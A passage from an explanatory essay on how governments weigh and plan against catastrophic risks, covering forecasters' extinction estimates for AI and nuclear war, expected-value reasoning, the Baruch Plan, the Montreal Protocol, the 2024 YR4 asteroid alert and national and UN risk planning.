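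This is a good reason to put less trust in the superforecasters' low figure for AI, because they based it partly on the view that powerful systems were a long way off. It is only a partial reason, because a forecaster who badly misjudged how fast machines would learn mathematics could still be right about whether they would kill anybody.

### Obesity on the same list as nuclear war

The tournament figures reached health ministers in October 2026, when a commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* presented a report on threats to health this century. According to *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026), the Commission had no historical record to model, so it used the tournament's odds of extinction from AI, which were 0.4% from the superforecasters and 3% from the experts.

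The Commission listed 17 threats and rated only two as having "extinction potential": nuclear war followed by famine, and the malicious use of AI, including to make biological weapons. According to Dockrill (2026), in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*, the Commission left out asteroids and supervolcanoes because they are very unlikely before 2100, and mirror bacteria because nobody has made them and it is too early to quantify the danger.

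Leaving out asteroids is reasonable. One at least five kilometres across hits Earth about every six million years, so the chance of an impact by 2100 is about one in 80,000, while the superforecasters put the chance of extinction from nuclear war at one in 1,400. Mirror bacteria are a harder case because their probability is unknown, which doesn't mean it is small. That nobody has made them yet is not enough reason to leave them out, since nobody has yet made an AI that could help kill everyone either.

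To compare such different threats, the Commission used the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, which is one year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. For each threat, it estimated how many DALYs separate the best plausible future from the worst between 2025 and 2100. It calls this the "amenable" burden, because policy could affect it. Obesity, together with poor diet and inactivity, accounts for 23.1 billion DALYs, about as many as 46 Covid-19 pandemics. The burdens of the 17 threats cannot be added together, because the same person can suffer from several of them.

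Stoppel (2026), in *Die größten Gefahren für die Menschheit*, reports that the Commission considers some other threats even more consequential than AI and nuclear war. This sounds absurd, but a rough calculation shows how it could be true. If 8.2 billion people each lost 40 years of healthy life, extinction would cost about 330 billion DALYs. Multiplying by the probability gives:

at 0.4%: about 1.3 billion DALYs

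at 3%: about 10 billion DALYs

Both figures are well below the one for obesity. Hubinger of Anthropic thinks the risk from AI within a decade is above 10%. At 10%, the figure for AI would be 33 billion, which is higher than the one for obesity. The ranking therefore depends on whose guess is used, and on stopping the count in 2100, which leaves out nearly everything that longtermists care about.

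A list of burdens is a poor guide to spending because a planner needs to know how much harm the next billion dollars would prevent. No programme could move the world from the worst plausible future for obesity to the best, for example.

### Whether guesses belong in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that AI is a normal technology, think governments should not use the tournament's extinction figures at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they explain that an insurer can work out the chance of a car accident from thousands of earlier ones, and that astronomers can extrapolate from many small asteroid impacts to rare large ones because they understand the physics. Extinction by AI, they argue, has no comparable cases and no reliable theory, so estimates of it rest only on personal judgement, or "feelings dressed up as numbers".

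Intuitive estimates of such probabilities vary widely. A quarter of the tournament's AI experts put the chance of extinction by AI at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less.

A forecaster's record does not reveal much about how well they estimate tiny probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a probability below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000, yet under a common scoring rule it would take something like a hundred million forecasts to show that the other was better. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that published estimates of extinction risk are too high, partly because people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up AI safety or forecasting.

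Their most important point is about legitimacy. A government that restricts AI burdens people who may reasonably reject its view of the danger, and it owes them a better explanation than a guess. They recommend that governments choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can verify an estimate of 0.38% or 3%. But a government can't avoid acting on some estimate. If it spends nothing on a danger, it behaves as though the risk were too low to be worth the money. The same doubt also applies to their own claim that restricting AI is likely to increase existential risk, which is a judgement about probability with no more of a record behind it than the estimates they criticise.

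The finance minister in the earlier example could defend a budget of 500 billion dollars a year if the annual chance of disaster was one in a hundred, or 50 million if it was one in a million. A minister who thinks the two equally likely should use the average, about 0.5%, which justifies about 250 billion. If the minister gives the higher figure only a 1% chance of being right, the average is still about 0.01%, which justifies 5 billion. The higher figure largely determines the average unless the minister is nearly certain that it is wrong. Averaging therefore lets the minister choose a budget without knowing the probability, but the budget then depends on how seriously the minister takes the most worried experts.

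*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) recommends that analysts also use methods that do not require a single probability. Even a plain range shows how little anyone knows.

### When the argument may be wrong

The risk from particle accelerators is hard to weigh because experts' estimates of it are extremely small. Before a collider opened near New York in 2000, some people feared that it might produce "strangelets", hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert the whole Earth into the same kind of matter. A safety study put the risk at less than two in a billion per year. It relied on the fact that cosmic rays have struck the Moon and stars for billions of years, often with more energy than any machine can produce, without destroying them. Rees and the astronomer Piet Hut had introduced this kind of argument in 1983.

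Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that such a figure is correct only if the reasoning behind it is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

In their example, a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks very solid, but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is still only one in a thousand. So:

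P(X) = 10^−9 × 0.999 + 10^−3 × 10^−3 ≈ 1.001 × 10^−6

The risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times higher than the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a mistake.

One in a thousand is not a pessimistic allowance for error, since Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Physicists have also made serious mistakes when they knew the stakes were high. In 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen bomb expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but they had overlooked a reaction in one of its ingredients. The bomb yielded 15 megatons, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

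The collider study had about 30 steps. If each had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%. The study did contain an error, which Max Tegmark and Bostrom noticed in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. People could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, so the Earth's survival was weaker evidence of safety than it had seemed in the study. After correcting for this, they still concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year.

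*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that a physicist from CERN, the European laboratory, spoke of probabilities below 10^−40. A number that small is useless to a judge or a minister, because the chance that someone made a mistake in estimating it is far larger.

The weak point in the formula is the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails, which nobody knows how to estimate. It could be small, just as an error in an engineer's calculations doesn't usually mean that the bridge will fall down. If it were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total would be only two in a billion.

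The best remedy is a second argument that does not depend on the first. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, both are flawed only one time in a million. The total in the example then drops from one in a million to about two in a billion. Physicists did something like this for CERN's Large Hadron Collider, which some people feared would create black holes. They argued that such black holes should evaporate at once. If that were wrong, any that lasted should keep their electric charge, so the Earth would already have trapped some made by cosmic rays. If that were wrong too, dangerous ones would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

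This reasoning justifies raising only very small probability estimates. If an estimate is already 3%, a mistake in the argument behind it could just as easily mean that the true figure is lower. The reasoning therefore gives grounds to distrust an assurance that something is practically impossible, but not to increase the tournament's figures for AI.

### Expected value at the extremes

Suppose a government accepts some estimate of the risk. The simplest rule is to choose whatever has the highest expected value. If a programme lowers the chance that all 8.2 billion people die by 0.1 percentage points, then

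0.001 × 8,200,000,000 = 8,200,000

so it saves 8.2 million lives in expectation. By this rule it is better than a health programme certain to save five million, although it will most likely make no difference to whether anybody lives.

The economist Martin Weitzman, writing about climate change in 2009, showed that the rule can break down when the worst outcomes are bad enough. Scientists have too few observations to know how widely the possible outcomes are spread, so extreme warming remains more likely than a normal bell curve would imply. If the harm also grows fast enough as people approach destitution, the expected loss has no limit. Weitzman called this the "dismal theorem".

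A simplified example shows how it happens. Beyond some point, let each further degree of warming do three times as much harm as the one before. If each is also half as likely, its contribution to the expected loss is 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 times the previous one:

1 + 1.5 + 2.25 + 3.4 + …

and the total grows without end. If each degree is instead a quarter as likely, the ratio is 0.75 and the total settles at 4. The two cases may look almost the same for ordinary amounts of warming. What separates them is how quickly the likelihood of the extremes falls, and there are hardly any data about that.

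Weitzman thought the calculation needed some cap on the loss, and that the answer would then depend heavily on where the cap was. He did not conclude that people should spend everything they have on preventing climate change. Another economist, William Nordhaus, replied that the theorem holds only under special assumptions, one of which is that people would make almost any sacrifice to avoid a minute chance of total ruin. They plainly would not, since they accept a small risk of death when they drive to the shops. The theorem is still a good warning against cost estimates that consider only the most likely outcomes, because most of the expected loss may come from less likely ones.

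"Pascal's mugging", an objection that Yudkowsky named in 2007 and Bostrom later wrote up as a dialogue, raises a similar difficulty. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a fantastic reward. Pascal thinks there is perhaps one chance in a quadrillion that this is true. The mugger then promises more, until the expected value of handing over the wallet exceeds the money in it. A rule of maximising expected value must have something wrong with it if anyone can exploit it by promising a large enough reward.

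The objection is a problem for some longtermist arguments. With Bostrom's smallest estimate of 10^16 future lives, a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of securing the future is worth

10^16 × 10^−15 = 10 lives

which is more than saving nine people for certain. Few people would let the nine die.

A government that ignores every risk below some probability threshold could miss a much larger total, since a thousand separate risks of one in a million add up to about 0.1%. Ord and colleagues offer a better reason to disregard a risk when nobody can describe how the disaster would come about. Dropping a pencil might conceivably destroy the world, but so might not dropping it, and the two possibilities cancel out. This argument does not apply to engineered diseases or nuclear war, where the mechanism is fairly clear.

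Planning against these dangers differs from Pascal's mugging because their probabilities are far higher than one in a quadrillion. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1%, and people insure their houses against risks of that order. If only people now alive count, the stakes also can't exceed 8.2 billion lives, so a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of saving them all is worth less than a hundred-thousandth of one life. The same limit keeps the expected loss in Weitzman's theorem from growing without bound.

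### How far precaution helps

Some people prefer to follow a precautionary principle instead of calculating. Hardly anyone who plans against rare disasters would disagree with its mild form, which governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio. Under that form, a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage.

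The strong form of the precautionary principle prohibits anything that might cause a catastrophe until its proponents have shown that it is safe. This gives no answer when both choices are dangerous. Research on influenza viruses might start a pandemic or help to stop one, so the principle seems to forbid both doing the research and banning it. The principle would also have kept particle colliders closed permanently, because no safety argument can eliminate the chance of error.

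Precaution is more useful where regulators judge projects one at a time. A one-in-10,000 chance of disaster may look acceptable for a single experiment, but if regulators approve a thousand such experiments, the chance of at least one disaster is about 10%. Precaution also makes sense when delay would sacrifice little and the harm would be permanent. Mirror bacteria meet both conditions, so a moratorium on making them is easier to defend than a halt to all AI research.

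### What ordinary cost–benefit analysis supports

Governments already decide how much to spend on safety by estimating what their citizens would pay for a small reduction in the risk of death, then funding the measures that cost less. The economist Charles Jones used much the same method for AI. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that this standard method justifies far more spending on preventing catastrophes than governments now do, without appealing to longtermism.

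American agencies value a life at roughly 10 million dollars. The United States has about 340 million people, so cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save 340,000 American lives in expectation, worth 3.4 trillion dollars. A programme that cut the risk by a hundredth as much would still be worth 34 billion dollars to Americans alone.

Shulman and Thornley think the longtermist argument implies more than voters in a democracy would accept. If the whole future is at stake, people now alive would have to make extreme sacrifices for minute reductions in risk. Shulman and Thornley would instead let governments also count what citizens are willing to pay for the sake of later generations, which is probably more than nothing but limited.

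This method can also meet part of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, because a planner can work backwards from the cost. Suppose an international programme costs 10 billion dollars a year and would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction. Valuing each life at one million dollars, to allow for lower incomes in most countries, makes the loss 8.2 quadrillion dollars. The programme breaks even when

0.1 × p × 8,200,000 billion dollars = 10 billion dollars

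which gives an annual risk p of about one in 82,000. The minister doesn't have to decide whether the superforecasters or the experts are right, only whether the true risk is above that level. The superforecasters' figure for all causes works out at about one in 7,800 a year, and their figure for AI alone at about one in 20,000. Natural causes would not be enough. At the ceiling of one in 870,000 a year, a programme that removed a tenth of the natural risk of extinction would be worth less than a billion dollars a year.

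This rule gives the firmest support, of those considered here, for planning without counting future generations, and it supports Rees's priorities better than the longtermists'. The superforecasters' figures imply 82 million expected deaths from extinction by 2100 (1% of 8.2 billion), and at least 66 million more from the 8% chance of a disaster that kills more than a tenth of humanity but leaves survivors. A planner who counts only people now alive therefore has nearly as much reason to prevent disasters with survivors as to prevent extinction. Extinction matters more on the experts' figures, which imply about 490 million expected deaths from it and at least 115 million from disasters with survivors.

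The least certain number in the break-even calculation may be the assumed one-tenth reduction in risk. Governments can test whether a warning system detects an outbreak sooner and count the hospitals that have masks and fuel. They know much less about how far a treaty on superintelligence would lower the risk. If it lowered the risk by a thousandth instead of a tenth, the same 10 billion dollars would be worth spending only if the annual risk were above one in 820.

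## What international planning has achieved and could achieve

The best evidence of how far a treaty can lower a risk comes from past attempts at treaties. How frightened governments were does not explain which attempts succeeded. In 1946 they failed to agree on controls for the atomic bomb, which alarmed them far more than the ozone-depleting chemicals in spray cans that they agreed to limit in 1987.

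### Why states underprovide safety

People benefit from a public good, such as national defence, whether or not they pay for it, so governments fund it by taxing everyone. The economist Scott Barrett explains in Resources' *Why we need to focus on global public goods* that no world government can tax countries to fund protection against asteroids or epidemics, so each country is tempted to let others pay.

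Suppose each of 100 countries could spend $1 billion on a safety measure, and each billion spent is worth $50 million to every country. If all pay, each gets $5 billion worth of safety for $1 billion. But a country that pays alone gets back only $50 million, and one that refuses while the rest pay is $950 million better off than if it had paid. An agreement therefore has to make each country better off joining than staying out. In the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), Barrett calls such agreements self-enforcing.

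How hard international planning is depends on which countries' efforts are needed. Barrett thinks one country would deflect an asteroid that threatened human extinction, even without help, because it would save itself. He calls this a single best effort.

Climate change depends on the total emissions of all countries, so even the largest emitters can't solve it alone. Ozone depletion is the same kind of problem, because it depends on the total amount of ozone-destroying chemicals that countries release.

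Eradicating smallpox depended on the weakest link. The last case outside a laboratory's reach, in Barrett's account the last endemic one, occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the disease would have survived if health workers had failed to isolate the patient and vaccinate his contacts. If 190 countries each have a 99% chance of stamping out a disease, the chance that all of them succeed is

0.99^190 ≈ 15%

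Eradicating a disease requires every country to eliminate it. If each country has a 99.9% chance of succeeding, the chance that all of them succeed is 83%. A rich country may therefore protect itself best by paying for clinics in a poor one. Somalia's government fell in 1991, and Barrett doubts that the world could eradicate smallpox today.

Controlling new pathogens is mainly a weakest-link problem too, since an outbreak can take hold wherever laboratories are careless or doctors are slow to report cases. Inventing a vaccine depends more on the single best effort, because one team's success can protect everyone if other countries can get the doses.

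Nuclear weapons don't fit any of these types well. Barrett's *Why cooperate?* has a separate chapter on "mutual restraint", in which states agree on what they ought not to do.

Barrett (2013) also found that treaties can easily coordinate countries if the threshold for a catastrophe is certain and avoiding it is worth far more than it costs. Suppose ten countries must together make 80 units of cuts to avoid a catastrophe, at a cost of 1 per unit. If each promises eight, a country that backs out saves 8 but causes the catastrophe, so it keeps its promise as long as the catastrophe would cost it more than 8.

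Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere from 60 to 100 units. Each unit a country withholds saves it 1 and raises the chance of catastrophe by only 1/40, so it will keep its promise only if it would lose more than 40 from the catastrophe. *Collective Action to Avoid Catastrophe* (Barrett, 2016) identifies circumstances in which rational players guarantee a catastrophe that all would be better off avoiding.

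Uncertainty makes it harder to plan against most of the dangers Rees describes. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, but nobody knows how many warheads would cause a nuclear winter, or how capable an AI system would have to be before people lost control of it.

### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and its government asked a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, how the world could control them. The committee turned to a group of consultants that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and was headed by David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company. The consultants did not think inspections would be enough, so they proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb. The authority would spread its plants among many countries,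 so that none would have a decisive lead if the system broke down.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. On 14 June Baruch told the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission that its members had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). He had made important changes to the plan. Lilienthal's group had deliberately left out penalties to avoid suggesting that it distrusted the Soviet Union, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. Baruch insisted on guaranteed punishment for violators, which no country could veto.

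Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and only then discuss how to check compliance. Each state would punish violations under its own laws, and the Soviet Union would keep its Security Council veto.

Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have to open its uranium deposits to a survey at the start, while the United States would keep its bombs until the last stage and could back out before then. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviets had only two cards, American ignorance of their research and of their uranium, and that the plan made them show both before the Americans decided whether to play. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) calls this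 arrangement a hidden American veto.

Baruch spent much of his effort on the Soviet veto, which Acheson and others thought hardly mattered. If a great power broke the treaty, the only real sanction would be the threat of war, and other countries could make that threat whatever the voting rules were.

The Commission approved Baruch's plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The vote achieved nothing, because the Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council.

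Better diplomacy probably would not have saved the Baruch Plan. Soviet archives described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show some softening of the Soviet position in autumn 1946. A Soviet scientific adviser warned that his country seemed to oppose verification altogether, and in November Stalin approved a proposal for special inspection bodies under the Security Council. But in August 1945 he had started a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up the bomb.

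Many American officials were no more willing. They were sending soldiers home from Europe and relied on the bomb to offset the Soviet army. They also expected to keep their monopoly for many years, so an arms race seemed a distant problem.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that there were more than enough reasons for the Baruch Plan to fail. The hardest obstacle to remove was that any inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have shown it which Soviet sites to bomb. They think an agreement might have been possible if the United States and the Soviet Union had been equally strong, or if Stalin had died in 1945. They also caution that this is a single case with thin Soviet records. The plan's failure is good evidence that a frightening weapon isn't enough to make rivals cooperate, but it does little to show that they can never agree to control one.

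### The Montreal Protocol

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Ozone blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. In 1985 British scientists reported that a large share of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring.

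Two years later, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol. At first it only required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. As substitutes improved, governments tightened it, and rich countries had to end nearly all production by 1996.

The United States had an unusually strong reason to join the Montreal Protocol. In the late 1980s its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would bring Americans about 3.6 trillion dollars in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from cancer, at a cost of about 21 billion. Barrett has often cited these figures, which imply that the country would have gained more than a trillion dollars even if it had acted alone. DuPont, the largest manufacturer of CFCs, also expected to sell the substitutes.

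Most countries had weaker incentives, so the negotiators added trade rules. Members could not buy CFCs from non-members, and later could not sell CFCs to them or import products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, from them. Such rules cost an outsider little when a treaty has few members, but once most of the outsider's customers have joined, staying out costs more than joining. The rules also gave companies less reason to move their factories to a country without limits. The protocol could take effect only after countries responsible for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so the first to join did not have to worry about acting alone.

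The Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply with its limits on ozone-depleting chemicals. China and India still didn't join until after rich countries agreed in 1990 to cover the added cost of switching to other chemicals through a Multilateral Fund. Rich and developing countries each hold half the seats on the fund's 14-member committee, and neither group can outvote the other. By 2023, rich countries had pledged more than four billion dollars to the fund.

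The Montreal Protocol has worked about as well as any treaty. Every UN member had ratified it by 2009. In a 2022 assessment, scientists working for the UN's weather and environment agencies reported that countries had phased out nearly 99% of the banned ozone-depleting substances. They expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic.

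The protocol has also survived a serious case of cheating. Governments report their own production and no inspectors visit the factories, but scientists can detect violations by measuring gases in the atmosphere. In 2018 the atmospheric scientist Stephen Montzka and colleagues found that emissions of the banned gas CFC-11 had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although reported production was close to zero. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped other scientists trace around half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to roughly their earlier level.

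Barrett told State of the Planet (2019), a Columbia University website, that the people who negotiated the Montreal Protocol "got it right" almost from the start. But he counts ozone protection and smallpox eradication among the relatively easy successes. Spray cans had no military use and the substitutes were affordable, so the trade rules had to win over governments that were reluctant to join but not afraid to.

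### The asteroid alarm of 2025

On 27 December 2024 a telescope in Chile detected 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres across, two days after it had passed closest to Earth. Astronomers soon found that it might hit Earth on 22 December 2032. The blast from an impact could cause damage up to 50 kilometres away, which would be a disaster for a city but would not threaten civilisation.

Governments have already agreed how to respond if an asteroid threatens Earth. In 2013 the UN General Assembly endorsed two groups. The International Asteroid Warning Network, which NASA coordinates, issues a warning when an object larger than ten metres has more than a 1% chance of impact. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, which the European Space Agency chairs, considers how to deflect the object if it is larger than 50 metres and could hit within 50 years. Its members include the space agencies of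 the United States, Russia, China and India. Preparations on the ground, such as planning for evacuation, should begin when the chance of impact within 20 years reaches 10%.

| Date in 2025 | NASA's estimate | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January | Just over 1% | The asteroid crossed the warning threshold |
| 29 January | 1.3% | The warning network alerted the planning group and the UN's space office, which informed governments |
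| Early February | About 2% | The planning group met in Vienna and decided to wait for more observations |
| 18 February | 3.1% | The estimate peaked, the highest ever for an asteroid of this size or larger |
| 20 February | 0.28% | New observations had nearly ruled out an impact |
| 24 February | 0.004% | The alarm was over |

The public could follow all of this on NASA's website. The rising estimate looked alarming, but astronomers expect such a rise even when an asteroid is going to miss. At first they knew only that the asteroid would pass somewhere along a very long stretch of space that included Earth. If that stretch is 1.27 million kilometres long and Earth is 12,700 kilometres wide, the chance of impact is about 1%. When better measurements shorten the stretch to 420,000 kilometres with Earth still inside, the chance rises to 3%. It drops almost to zero once measurements show that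 Earth is outside the stretch.

The warning system worked, but no government had to make the difficult decision of whether to launch a rocket. The planning group can only advise, so that decision would have fallen to a government with a suitable rocket. No rule determines which government should act, who should pay, or who would be liable if the attempt failed. A nuclear explosion might be the only option against a large asteroid found late, but the 1963 test ban treaty forbids nuclear explosions in space.

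Barrett's confidence that one country would act also applies best to an asteroid that threatens everyone. The asteroid 2024 YR4 could have hit somewhere along a line from the eastern Pacific across northern South America, the Atlantic and Africa to South Asia. The United States has the most experience of deflecting asteroids. In 2022 its DART spacecraft, which cost about 325 million dollars, hit a small asteroid and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour. But the United States would have had much less to lose from an impact by 2024 YR4 than Nigeria or India.

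Too small a deflection could create new victims by moving an asteroid's impact to a different country. Rees wrote that changing an asteroid's speed by a millimetre per second a few years ahead would be enough to make it miss. But even over ten years, that change moves it only about 300 kilometres on a straight-line calculation, or perhaps 1,000 allowing for how its orbit magnifies the effect. This might turn a near miss into a safe one, but an asteroid heading for the middle of the Earth would still hit. Governments should therefore decide before the next alarm how confident they must be that a mission will succeed, and who has to consent to it.

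### Why the results were so different

| | Baruch Plan | Montreal Protocol | Asteroid warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking on others | Inspectors on Soviet soil | Mostly measurements of the air | Telescopes in many countries |
| Rivalry | Only one side had the bomb | Companies competed, but had substitutes | Slight |
| Cost of taking part | Giving up a weapon or the chance to build one | Moderate, with help for poor countries | Small |
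| Military value | Enormous | None | Slight for warning, more for deflection |

These cases differ in too many ways to show which condition mattered most, but smallpox eradication does show that rivalry alone does not prevent cooperation. The Soviet Union proposed worldwide eradication in 1958 and supplied more than a billion doses of vaccine, and an American doctor led the final campaign. Neither superpower lost any military advantage by ending the disease in Africa and Asia.

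Military value is the more serious obstacle, and it also makes verification harder. A state can let inspectors check its refrigerators for CFCs without revealing anything important, but letting them into its weapons plants might expose secrets that help an enemy win a war. AI also has military value, which makes it closer to the atomic bomb than to CFCs, and the large profits companies can make from it are a further difficulty. Reporting a strange disease in poultry is much closer to the asteroid case, although the country may lose exports.

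### National plans for many dangers at once

The Montreal Protocol and the asteroid network each deal with one danger, but a government has to divide its money among many. A risk register is supposed to help with that choice. Officials describe a "reasonable worst case" for each danger and place that case on a grid of likelihood and impact.

Britain has published a National Risk Register since 2008. The 2023 edition scored each risk's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. The lowest likelihood score covered risks with less than a 0.2% chance of occurring, over five years for accidents and natural hazards and over two years for attacks. The highest impact score for deaths covered any event that would kill more than 1,000 people.

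Such a grid works well for floods and power cuts but hides the differences that matter most for extreme risks. A disaster with a 0.1% chance of killing 2,000 people and one with a 0.1% chance of killing seven million, a tenth of Britain's population, would get the same scores, although the expected deaths are 2 and 7,000. The superforecasters' estimate for human extinction, about one in 7,800 a year, falls in the lowest likelihood band, as would a risk a thousand times smaller.

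A House of Lords committee that included Rees examined the British system in *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021). It thought the government was too secretive about its assessments and gave too little attention to unlikely disasters and to how one disaster can cause another. It wanted an independent Office for Preparedness and Resilience under a government chief risk officer, and more investment in abilities that would help in any emergency.

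The government adopted some of this. In December 2022 it announced a head of resilience and an annual statement to Parliament, and in 2023 it published a much fuller register. But it kept responsibility inside the Cabinet Office and did not create the independent office. In July 2024 the public inquiry into Covid-19 found that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic, influenza. Officials who had planned for that in detail were poorly equipped for a different virus, much as Wildavsky would have predicted. The inquiry too called for an independent body.

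United States law went further. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which Congress passed in December 2022 as part of a defence bill, requires the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years and to repeat the assessment at least every ten years. The Act distinguishes events that would set back civilisation worldwide from human extinction. It also requires a strategy for meeting people's basic needs after a catastrophe, and an exercise to test that strategy.

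RAND, an American research organisation, published the first assessment in October 2024. Henry Willis and colleagues examined asteroids, supervolcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war, severe climate change and AI. They thought that the risks from the last four had increased or were likely to over the next decade, that the risk from volcanoes was constant, and that better defences could reduce the risk from asteroids. They compared the quality of the evidence as well as the size of each risk, which avoids some of the false precision of a grid. They found the risk from AI so uncertain that they recommended further research before detailed plans. Waiting for research is reasonable when choosing between expensive measures, but governments can store food and improve warning systems without knowing the probability.

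An assessment also has no effect unless somebody acts on it. In March 2025 President Trump ordered officials to shift more responsibility for preparedness to state and local governments. This may work for storms and floods, but states cannot deter a nuclear attack or negotiate with China.

### The United Nations and global shocks

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, proposed an "emergency platform" in 2021 for crises that affect many countries and several parts of the economy at once. He set out the details in March 2023. The platform would be a set of procedures, agreed beforehand, for bringing together governments, UN agencies, banks and companies within days. The Secretary-General would decide when to start it after consulting governments, and it would run for a limited time rather than as a permanent body.

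The proposal gave the UN no power over any country, but several governments worried that it would give the Secretary-General too much authority or duplicate existing agencies. By the time the General Assembly adopted its Pact for the Future in September 2024, the platform had been removed. In the pact, member states ask the Secretary-General only to "consider approaches" to strengthen the response to complex global shocks, within existing authorities and in consultation with them. Even with this text, sovereignty remained in dispute. Russia tried to add a late amendment about matters in which the UN should not intervene, and the Assembly voted 143 to 7 not to consider it.

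Two years later the UN published a survey of how ready international institutions were. About 1,300 people from governments, companies, universities and other organisations rated 28 risks between 19 February and 24 April 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN survey shows rising fears of major war* (2026). Dawn's *UN risk report warns world is unprepared for future crises* reports that the first such survey drew on about 1,100 people in 136 countries and identified eleven "global vulnerabilities" for which the world was unprepared.

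Respondents in 2026 thought institutions were less prepared for technological dangers than for most others. Of 28 dangers ranked by preparedness, AI and other frontier technologies came 24th, a breakdown of cybersecurity 26th and a geo-engineering disaster 27th (Yang, 2026, *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk*). The rankings don't show how prepared respondents thought institutions were for any of these dangers.

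In allAfrica's *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk* (2026), 86% of respondents said that funding for reducing risks was insufficient. The figure is less striking because some of them work for organisations that would receive the money. Respondents named weak coordination, a lack of political agreement and declining trust as the main obstacles, but still saw joint action by governments as by far the most effective remedy.

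The survey is probably most useful as a record of which dangers get attention. Large-scale war rose 16 places in the ranking of how soon people expected each danger to arrive, and most of the answers came in after the war in Iran had escalated. According to the United Nations, new pandemics and other biological risks fell more in perceived importance than any other risk, although AI has made it easier for trained people to work with dangerous pathogens. Rees's complaint that people neglect disasters until they happen seems to apply to experts and officials too, and Covid-19 held their attention for only a few years. Planning for a danger should therefore not depend on people deciding again every year that it matters.

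### A minimum plan that rivals could accept

A minimum plan would include only measures that leave each government free to act alone. Most of them already exist for at least one danger:

1. Governments agree on warning thresholds and on who must hear the warning, as they have for asteroids. They extend this to unusual outbreaks, very large eruptions and serious AI incidents.
2. Scientists from rival countries publish a joint assessment of extreme risks, with ranges instead of single numbers and no upper limit on the scale of harm.
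3. Food and fertiliser exporters agree in advance how far they may restrict sales in a crisis.
4. Rich countries pay for laboratories and clinics where outbreaks are most likely to go unnoticed.
5. Officials rehearse a global emergency together, using procedures like those Guterres proposed.

Such a plan could be worth its cost even if it achieved little. If it cost a billion dollars a year and removed a hundredth of the risk of extinction, the earlier calculation would justify it as long as the annual risk was above one in 82,000. It would also help in ordinary epidemics and famines, which are much more likely.

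Realists, who explain international politics by power and national interest, would object that states cooperate like this only when it hardly matters. A government will report an asteroid but hide a leak from a weapons laboratory. It will promise to keep exporting grain, then stop when its own voters are hungry. The plan would leave nuclear arsenals and the race to build AI untouched.

This is largely true, but the plan can still help. Even partly reliable rules on food exports could save millions of lives after one of the smaller nuclear wars that Xia and colleagues studied. Outbreaks are also becoming harder to hide, since other countries can sequence a virus from the first infected traveller. Governments have less reason to conceal an epidemic if they expect vaccines instead of a travel ban, just as farmers have less reason to conceal a sick flock if they are compensated for slaughtered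 poultry. Even promises that states would keep anyway can be useful if they settle in advance who calls whom.

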